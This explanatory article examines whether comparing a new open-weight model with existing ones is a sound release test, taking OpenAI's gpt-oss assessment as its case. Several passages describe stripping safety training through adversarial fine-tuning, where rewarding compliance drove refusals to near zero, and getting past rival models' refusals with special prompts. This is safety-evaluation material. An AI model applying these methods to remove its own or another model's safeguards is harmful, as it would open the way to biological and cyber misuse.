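# Comparing a new model with existing open models as a test for releasing its weights

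## What does it mean to ask whether a release advances the open-weight frontier?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers and governments have long argued about how to decide when it is safe to release one. One approach is to compare the new model with existing open-weight models. If the new model can do little that the existing ones cannot, releasing it should change little. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this kind of comparison in August 2025, when it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

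In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, OpenAI asked whether a hostile user could train the larger model to a level of biological or cyber ability that OpenAI counts as dangerous, and whether releasing it would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models". OpenAI answered no to both. The second question is less familiar, and the reason for asking it is what a developer gives up by publishing weights.

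### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts example by example. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's computers and get text back, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the numbers themselves. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers usually don't release the training data and training code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

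A developer can train a model to refuse, say, a request for help with a pathogen, but a user who has the weights may be able to undo this with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of how far a hostile user could push gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general science questions. An attacker can manage with much less equipment than OpenAI has. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and the attacker can get those examples by prompting the model itself. Only one skilled person needs to do the work, since everyone else can then download the altered version.

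Releasing the weights also removes safeguards that depend on the developer running the model, such as watching for abuse and closing accounts. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of state-backed hackers who had been using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted them, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

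The developer also cannot recall the model. It can delete the original file, but users can keep sharing their copies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that received OpenAI's comment, cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it. Legal takedown requests probably work better for the largest models, because most people need a commercial data centre to run them.

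Released weights cannot be recalled, and this affects release decisions in two opposing ways. A mistaken release is permanent, which is a reason for caution about the next model. Earlier releases are permanent too, so withholding a new model does not take away what attackers can already download. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in previous OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technologies, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

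### The absolute threshold

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that counts as dangerous regardless of what other models can do. For gpt-oss, the thresholds came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Under this policy, it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

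Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and requires them while a Critical model is still in development.

The version of the framework that applied to gpt-oss dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. In September, it placed a model at Critical for the first time when it gave Astra that rating in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

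When a closed model reaches High, the developer adds refusals, monitoring and access controls until the remaining risk is low enough. Most of these safeguards are unavailable for an open-weight model because users can remove whatever the developer adds, so reaching High comes close to ruling out release. OpenAI recognized this problem in 2024, writing that if a future model posed severe risks, the way to make an open release safer might be to strengthen defenses outside the model, for instance by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Tse and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, in which an open-weight model would cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

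### The comparative test and the combined rule

A different criterion, the comparative test, is whether the new model significantly exceeds existing open-weight models. The result depends on the date. A model that fails in March because it is too far ahead could pass unchanged in September if someone else has published a strong open-weight model in between.

An absolute threshold can also involve a comparison. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas the baseline in the comparative test moves with every stronger open-weight release.

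The two tests can be combined into one rule. Take some domain, such as biology, and suppose that a single scale measures capability in it. Then let

- C be the candidate's elicited capability, meaning what it can do after a serious effort, through training, tools or prompting, to bring out its full ability;
- T be the absolute threshold;
- F be the capability of the best existing open-weight model, that is, the open-weight frontier in this domain;
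- d be the margin, the amount by which a candidate may exceed F and still count as no significant advance.

The rule is to release only if

C < T and C ≤ F + d.

Under this rule, a developer releases the model only if it stays below the dangerous level, T, and is better than the best model anyone can already download by no more than a small margin, d. For example, T might be 60 and d might be 5 on an invented scale.

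| Best open model, F | Candidate, C | Below T = 60? | Within F + 5? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | Yes | Yes (limit 55) | Release |
| 40 | 53 | Yes | No (limit 45) | Withhold |
| 62 | 64 | No | Yes (limit 67) | Withhold |
| 50 | 68 | No | No (limit 55) | Withhold |

The rule blocks the candidate that scores 53 against a frontier of 40, even though 53 is below the danger threshold, T. Blocking it makes sense only if T can't be fully trusted. The threshold might be in the wrong place, or the tests might have missed something, and such an error would do the most harm if the release were a large jump beyond any open model already available.

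The candidate that scores 64 is over the danger line, but so is a model that people can already download. If the comparison were the only test, the candidate's weights would be released. The NTIA rejected that reasoning in 2024, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The rule as written does not allow release on that basis either.

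The candidate's ceiling is the lower of the threshold, T, and the comparison limit, F + d. The comparison limit applies until open-weight models improve enough for F + d to reach T, after which the threshold applies.

This analysis assumes that a model must be both below T and within F + d to be released. If meeting either condition were enough, the comparison would allow additional releases instead of restricting them, and three of the four candidates in the table would be released. OpenAI's answers in August 2025 do not settle which rule it had in mind, since a model that passes both tests would be released under either rule. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that their findings contributed to the decision. The version that requires both conditions is therefore a reconstruction, and a fairly charitable one.

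### What the symbols leave open

Each of the four quantities hides choices, and someone has to make them before the rule gives an answer.

C depends on who is assumed to be eliciting the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Assuming a weaker attacker would give a lower C. OpenAI also treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because tools and techniques keep improving. Since released weights can't be recalled, the C that matters is what users will get out of the model over the following years, which nobody can measure on release day.

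Using F requires deciding which models to include and how much effort to put into drawing out their capabilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for the comparison but not the baseline models. It is also unclear what "best" means when there are several tests. Suppose that one open model scores 60 on virology and 40 on laboratory protocols, that another has those scores the other way round, and that a candidate scores 60 on both. The candidate doesn't beat the highest existing score on either test, but its average is ten points higher than that of either model. Which comparison is right depends on whether an attacker could use a different existing model for each part of the job. This situation could happen in practice, since OpenAI found that no single open model consistently led the others in biology.

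OpenAI gave no number for d, only the word "significantly." A margin in test points is easy to apply, but a five-point difference may matter little in one part of the scale and a lot in another, where it separates a protocol that fails from one that works.

T is less precise than it looks, because the High threshold is a written description of what a model could help someone do, and a test score can only suggest that a model fits that description. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, but an internal group judges whether a model has reached High.

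### Where the comparison came from

The reasoning behind the comparative test goes back to a debate in early 2024, when the US government was studying whether to restrict open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the two sides were talking past one another because they had not said what they were comparing open models with. They proposed studying marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a model's accurate answer about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if a web search turns up the same information.

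Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The next steps are to present the evidence that open models increase that risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, which they noted did not mean the studies were wrong. They also wrote that their method was not a complete framework for release decisions, because it gave no way to weigh benefits against risks and could not deal with dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

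The NTIA took up the idea in its report to the President later that year and narrowed it. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies or from less capable AI models. The risk also had to come from future open models "over and above" those already released. That last condition is the closest precedent for OpenAI's question about the frontier. The agency included it because nobody can un-release a model, so restrictions work best on models that are not yet out. The agency also noted that most research on capabilities used models that were already public, so it could provide a baseline but little advance evidence of what the next release would add.

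In its March 2024 comment, which the gpt-oss model card quotes, OpenAI argued that a rigorous assessment of an open release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. In the terms used above, this is advice about how to measure C. OpenAI did not propose a comparison with existing open models in the comment.

Later writers have kept the comparison but want to add other tests. Tse and colleagues pair it with an analysis of the worst that a well-equipped attacker could do. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's policy site, advises against using marginal assessments alone, partly because baselines that grow more permissive over time can slowly raise the tolerance for harm.

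### Adding little capability and adding little risk

The 2024 writers were concerned with marginal risk, while OpenAI asked about capability in 2025. Capability is easier to measure, but it does not always match marginal risk.

A release can add a lot of risk with hardly any new capability. People could make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before image-generating models existed. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models here, because once somebody had tuned a model for the purpose, people with no skill could use it. Cost and hardware also affect who can use a model. If two models score the same on a biology test but one needs a data centre and the other runs on a laptop, the second is easier for attackers to use, and comparing scores won't reveal that. A small gain in capability may also supply the one step that an attacker was missing.

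Conversely, even a clear advance in capability might do little net harm if defenders can make good use of it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones at least as well. They warned that this judgment assumed defenders would keep their better access and invest in using it.

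So a score close to F is evidence about marginal risk, but it covers only one part of a six-step argument. Wallace and colleagues moved rather quickly from comparing biology scores to concluding that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open-weight models. That conclusion may well have been true, but inferring it from the scores also requires assuming that the new model was no easier to obtain, run or adapt than the models it resembled, and that any small lead it had did not help with a step where attackers were stuck.

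## How did OpenAI apply the test to gpt-oss?

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss in three steps, mainly testing gpt-oss-120b, the larger and more capable of the two gpt-oss models. It first checked the version users would receive against its High thresholds. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and checked those against the same thresholds. Finally, it compared the biology results with those of other open-weight models.

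### The default model

OpenAI first ran automated tests in all three categories of its Preparedness Framework. It found that the default model did not reach its indicative thresholds for High capability in any of them.

This result matters much less for an open model than it would for a closed one. For example, the default model scored about zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. That score gives almost no information about what the model can do once a user has removed the refusals.

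OpenAI therefore adversarially fine-tuned the model in biology and cybersecurity, the two categories where it thought the model had a plausible chance of reaching High. It left out AI self-improvement because it judged the model too far from High to reach it with modest extra training.

### Simulating an attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could gather specialist data and had a generous computing budget of seven figures in dollars. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. At that price, the attacker could spend about as much on altering the model as the original training run cost, so a lack of expertise probably does more than a lack of money to stop such an attacker from building a rival model.

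Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. They started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and continued training it with the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They set the model to its highest reasoning effort in both training and testing.

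For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained away the model's refusals, trained it to search the web while working on a problem, and added specialist biology data. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they aimed some of the extra training at that skill. Assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They accepted this because they wanted an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

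The training raised the biology scores substantially. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, and less from new biological skill. This affects the comparison with other open models, which OpenAI mostly ran without browsing.

Wallace and colleagues also tried to raise the model's scores by having it answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer, but the scores did not improve.

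OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. They removed the refusals from both, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The reduction therefore seems to have done little to make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology data back, though they also list further training of this kind as something that could have raised their scores.

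### The five biology tests

The model card reports five biology tests. Most are harmless stand-ins that test laboratory skills an attacker would need, without asking about weapons. OpenAI compared the scores with several kinds of human expert baseline. Some are averages or medians, and others are 80th percentiles, which only the top fifth of experts exceed. A consensus baseline on a multiple-choice test is the score a group would get by always giving its members' most common answer, and it is usually higher than most individuals' scores.

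The long-form biorisk questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. An AI model graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgment. Wallace and colleagues put the human expert baseline at roughly 20%. gpt-oss scored near zero at the start of fine-tuning because of its refusals, and above that baseline by the end. Once OpenAI had got round their refusals, the other open models also seemed able to put together information on all five stages.

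**Virology troubleshooting.** SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. All the models beat the average human score of 40%, and o3, a closed OpenAI model, did best. The test was designed for models that can read images, which gpt-oss cannot do, so Wallace and colleagues replaced it with the 101 questions from SecureBio's updated version that need no images. Human experts average 22% on the full updated test, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

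The tacit knowledge and troubleshooting evaluation asks multiple-choice questions about know-how that people pick up from colleagues or at the bench and seldom write down. To answer them, a person might have to track down a paper's author or have tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. All the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with PhDs, but none beat the consensus baseline of 80%.

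ProtocolQA has 108 questions adapted from a dataset by FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question introduces a serious error into a commonly published laboratory protocol, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the original multiple-choice options, which makes the test harder and closer to real work. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. All the models scored below both the median expert score of 42% and a higher baseline of 54%, which the model card describes as a consensus score and Wallace and colleagues describe as the 80th percentile.

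OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for the gpt-oss assessment. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes, such as preparing a tissue sample incorrectly. OpenAI kept 52 protocols from more than 100 submissions, each with three questions. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and Wallace and colleagues gave the models the same 52 questions. OpenAI used the experts' 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, and all the models scored below it.

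The models with browsing could have looked up some answers, so OpenAI blocked certain websites during the virology and ProtocolQA tests. It also used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review the flagged attempts.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did well on questions that called for textual knowledge, but it fell short of experts at working out why a procedure had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology. According to the model card, it missed the indicative thresholds on debugging complex protocols.

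A lot therefore depended on ProtocolQA. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the fine-tuning method, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations. METR also reported that ProtocolQA had overestimated performance until OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. TroubleshootingBench strengthens the case somewhat, because the models also fell short there, and it tests a similar skill with material they could not have memorised.

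OpenAI had a second reason for placing gpt-oss below High. It had already judged o3 to be below High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of their four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth, tacit knowledge. (The model card has o3 first on tacit knowledge too, possibly because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one.) OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology in July 2025, so in practice it drew the line somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. The check against an absolute threshold therefore also relied partly on a comparison, though with closed models.

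### The cybersecurity results

The main cyber test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve hidden text. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model came within three percentage points of o3, which OpenAI had judged well below High in cybersecurity.

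The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity, and the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Browsing and removing refusals had helped most in biology, but neither helped much here. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try browsing in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as mismanaging time, mishandling tools and giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve performance, and none added more than four points.

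An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional results:

success rate after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and each further attempt adds less to the chance of success when α is lower. The fitted curve reaches a 75% success rate after 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

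OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated computer networks where the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. No model solved any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some success when given a rough plan as a hint, while the model card reports none. Either way, the ranges provide strong evidence that the models lacked skills needed for autonomous attacks. But they are a poor way to compare models, because a weak model and a somewhat better one would both score zero.

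OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues set out to ask whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier in both biology and cybersecurity, but they used only o3 as a baseline in the cyber tests, and their conclusion about the frontier covers only biology. In the model card, OpenAI formally posed the question only for biology, saying that gpt-oss had shown the most capability there. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* left out this limit and presented the conclusion as one about dangerous capabilities in general.

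### The baseline changed during the assessment

OpenAI began the biology comparison with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its main baseline. SecureBio, which assessed gpt-oss from outside OpenAI, also used R1-0528, as the most capable open-weight model then available.

SecureBio's assessment included four automated tests. One covered the knowledge needed to work with particular human pathogens, and another covered common methods in molecular biology. The third was the text-only version of the virology test, and the last had 70 questions requiring expertise that only a few biologists have. On average across the four, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing, and about the same as o3. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Across this wider set of tests, gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528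 but was less reliable than OpenAI's o3 models and showed less depth.

Partway through the process, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, two more Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI added them to the comparison and ran its own follow-up tests. OpenAI said it did this because SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528, and because the browsing setup for R1-0528 had introduced some uncertainty. It found that the two newer models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

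Under the combined rule, F rose while C stayed the same. When R1-0528 was the best open model, gpt-oss was ahead by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Without a figure for the margin, d, it is unclear whether gpt-oss would have passed if the assessment had ended a little earlier. OpenAI cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when it explained its answer.

SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and Wallace and colleagues did not run the two models on SecureBio's four tests. The finding that gpt-oss had a lead and the finding that others had caught up therefore come largely from different tests. Together, they do not show that either new model closed a measured gap of 3 to 5 points.

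### What the comparison found

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the other open models in two ways. One comparison used the fine-tuned gpt-oss, with browsing, and the other models without any fine-tuning and mostly without browsing. Wallace and colleagues report these results on four of the tests, with o3 included for reference:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
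|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly higher than R1-0528 | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Higher, by a statistically significant amount | Lower |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in this comparison. Wallace and colleagues point out that the conditions favoured it, so its true lead is probably smaller than the measured one. To get some idea of what browsing would add to an open model, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to be built on DeepSeek's R1.

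The other comparison used the released gpt-oss without browsing, which made for a fairer match between the models. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

An attacker could fine-tune any of these models and give it a browser, so the natural test would compare a fine-tuned gpt-oss with a fine-tuned Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2. Neither comparison quite does this. Wallace and colleagues said they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model.

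The TroubleshootingBench results are awkward for OpenAI's answer because both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant amount. Better conditions for gpt-oss may therefore not explain the whole lead. The test also covers practical knowledge that is not available online, which is arguably what a novice most needs and can't get elsewhere. However, gpt-oss scored below the 36.4% threshold, and a lead among models that all fall short of a good expert may not matter much in practice.

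gpt-oss could have failed the comparative test on this result alone if the test had required a model to stay close to the frontier on every evaluation, but OpenAI relied on the results for "most" of them. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

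## How reliable is a finding that a model adds little?

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not a significant advance because its biology scores were close to those of existing open models. Close scores may mean that the models are about equally capable, but they can also come from comparing the wrong versions or using a test too small to tell the models apart. In those cases, the comparison could miss a real advance.

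### Which version of gpt-oss counts

OpenAI described the comparison in more than one way. In the model card's opening summary, it wrote that on most tests the default performance of at least one existing open model came close to that of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Later in the card, it wrote that another open model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b, without mentioning fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues made the second claim explicitly about the released model without browsing, and they described the fine-tuned model as generally the most capable open model.

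These statements are compatible if "near" is loose enough, but they are not equally good evidence. Let C0 and C1 be the candidate's scores before and after fine-tuning, and let F0 and F1 be the same scores for the best existing open model. Attackers can fine-tune either model, so the lead that matters is C1 − F1. OpenAI measured two other differences:

C1 − F0 = (C1 − F1) + (F1 − F0)

C0 − F0 = (C1 − F1) + (F1 − F0) − (C1 − C0)

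Comparing a fine-tuned candidate with an unmodified rival overstates the candidate's real lead, which is its lead when both are fine-tuned, by whatever fine-tuning would have added to the rival. If the measured lead is small, the real lead is probably smaller. Comparing two unmodified models gives the right answer only if fine-tuning would help both equally. Suppose both score 50 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raises the candidate to 60 but would raise the rival only to 54. Comparing the unmodified models shows no lead, and comparing the fine-tuned candidate with the unmodified rival shows a lead of 10 points, but the real lead is 6.

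So the claim in OpenAI's summary would better support its conclusion, but whether the claim holds depends on how loosely "near" is defined. If a slight lead counts as near, the claim holds in Wallace and colleagues' results on every test except TroubleshootingBench, or three of the four.

### Which way unequal testing pushes the result

Most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, as Wallace and colleagues recognised, so a rival that still did better was probably more capable. The table shows how each difference likely affected the fine-tuned gpt-oss's lead.

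| Feature of the comparison | Likely effect on the measured lead |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals | Too large |
| gpt-oss could browse, and most rivals could not | Too large |
| OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks resembling the tests | Too large |
| OpenAI may have left out a stronger open model | Too large |
| Rivals may have seen published test questions in training | Too small |
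| OpenAI may not have brought out gpt-oss's full ability | Too small |

Wallace and colleagues write that their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, they had plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also gave the model simple tools, whereas an attacker might divide the work among several copies of it or combine it with other models. An outside reviewer recommended that in every evaluation OpenAI have the model make several attempts and select the best one. OpenAI declined because it had already tried this in some of the testing and expected little further gain.

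These omissions affect the two release criteria differently. If gpt-oss can do more than OpenAI measured, it is closer to the absolute threshold, regardless of what other open models can do. But its lead over those models is larger than measured only if better methods would improve its results more than theirs. The other models received much less help in the tests, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was.

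Removing the baseline models' safeguards could raise their scores further, but it is hard to say by how much. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured the effect of removing safeguards from open Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous capabilities increased substantially, and they increased more in larger models. This suggests that the large models OpenAI used as baselines could gain a lot. But OpenAI had already used special prompts to get round these models' refusals on the long-form biology questions, and its other biology tests were harmless enough that refusals were less of a problem. The baseline scores may therefore already include some of the gain.

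A fairer comparison would also need an agreed way to fine-tune models for testing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found no standard procedure. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Results depend on the training data, settings such as the learning rate, and how the tester draws out the model's abilities, so two careful teams could fine-tune the same model and get different values for C.

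The next developer will therefore find few fine-tuned scores to use as a baseline and may have to produce them itself. It may not have to repeat OpenAI's whole procedure, though. Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing, so doing both to the strongest one or two rivals might remove much of the imbalance.

### A baseline made from several models

OpenAI's claim was that on most tests *some* open model came close to gpt-oss, and it could be a different model each time. This amounts to comparing gpt-oss with a composite baseline, an imaginary model that has the best existing score on every test. Suppose there are three existing models and three tests:

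| | Planning | Troubleshooting | Bench know-how | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 40 | 45 | 52 |
| Model Y | 45 | 65 | 40 | 50 |
| Model Z | 40 | 45 | 70 | 52 |
| Composite of X, Y and Z | 70 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Candidate | 68 | 64 | 69 | 67 |

The candidate doesn't set a record on any test, so it adds nothing under the composite comparison. But its average is 15 points higher than that of any single model people can download.

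The difference may be larger in practice if a project needs all three skills. If each score is the chance of getting that part of the project right, and the three chances are independent, someone using only Model X succeeds with probability 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 13%. The figure is the same for Model Z and about 12% for Model Y. For the candidate it is 30%, more than twice as high. But someone who uses X for planning, Y for troubleshooting and Z for bench know-how succeeds about 32% of the time, slightly more often than someone using only the candidate.

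The composite is a fair baseline if attackers can switch between models and know when to. An expert could perhaps do this, but a novice may struggle, because working out which model gives the best troubleshooting advice takes some of the knowledge that the novice lacks. Switching is also harder when a problem involves several skills at once and doesn't divide neatly into steps. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help to novices, so a composite baseline probably overstates somewhat how much the existing models would help them.

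In the gpt-oss comparison, OpenAI named different rivals as close on different tests, and the published results don't show how close any single rival came across all of them. OpenAI could address this by reporting both the best score on each test and the best overall record of any one model.

### How large the noise is

A test score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays by chance, is

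√(p(1 − p)/n).

The version of TroubleshootingBench that OpenAI used for the models has 52 questions. If a model answers 30% correctly, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/52), or about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 18% to 42%, which includes OpenAI's 36.4% threshold for the test.

Comparing two models adds noise because both scores are uncertain. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. But models tend to do badly on the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the difference falls back to about 6 points.

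Suppose a candidate really is 10 points better than its closest rival. With a standard error of 6 points, a test of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 35% of the time. The true lead would have to be around 18 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding one. A result of "no significant difference" on 52 questions is therefore quite likely even when the new model is much better.

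OpenAI did find a statistically significant difference on TroubleshootingBench, which suggests that gpt-oss's lead there was fairly large. The true lead may still be smaller than the measured one. On a small test, a lead usually reaches significance only when chance inflates it, so significant leads tend to be overestimates.

Comparing the candidate with the highest score among several rivals creates another error, which makes the candidate look like less of an advance. If three rivals each have a true score of 30% and their errors are independent, the highest of their measured scores will average about 35%. The inflation is smaller when the rivals answer the same questions, because they then share part of the error. A developer could avoid it by picking the strongest rival on one set of questions and measuring the candidate's lead over it on another.

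Small tests can also make the usual error bars too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many evaluations in which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The standard formula works especially badly when a model gets everything wrong, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range in such cases. The choice of formula hardly matters for a score of 30% on 52 questions, but it would matter for OpenAI's cyber ranges, where every model scored zero.

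OpenAI could have reduced the noise on TroubleshootingBench by using all three questions written for each protocol, or 156 in total. If the questions were independent, this would cut the standard error from about 6 points to 4. The real improvement would be smaller because a model that answers one question about a protocol correctly is likely to answer the other two correctly as well. Asking each question several times also reduces the noise, but it cannot remove the uncertainty from having so few questions.

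### Testing whether a lead is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference between the models and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. This is sensible for a developer that wants to show its model is better. But it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place when the developer wants to show that its model is *not* much better, because a less informative test is then easier to pass.

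Medical researchers address this problem with non-inferiority tests, which start from the assumption that a new treatment is unacceptably worse than the existing one and require evidence to rule this out. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes a version for safety, which aims to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount.

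For an open-weight release, the developer would choose the margin, d, and record it before running the tests. It would test the candidate and the baseline model on the same questions and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's lead, C − F. The candidate would pass only if the whole interval lay below d. Until then, the developer would have to treat the candidate as a possible advance.

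Suppose that d is 5 points and the candidate leads by 2 on a 52-question test. The interval runs from about −10 to +14, so the candidate fails, even though the measured lead is well within the margin. An exact tie would fail as well, because leads of up to 12 points would remain plausible. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two models are truly equal, the developer would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21/0.05² ≈ 660 questions.

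The 0.21 is the variance of the difference on a single question, under the same assumptions as before. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of questions required.

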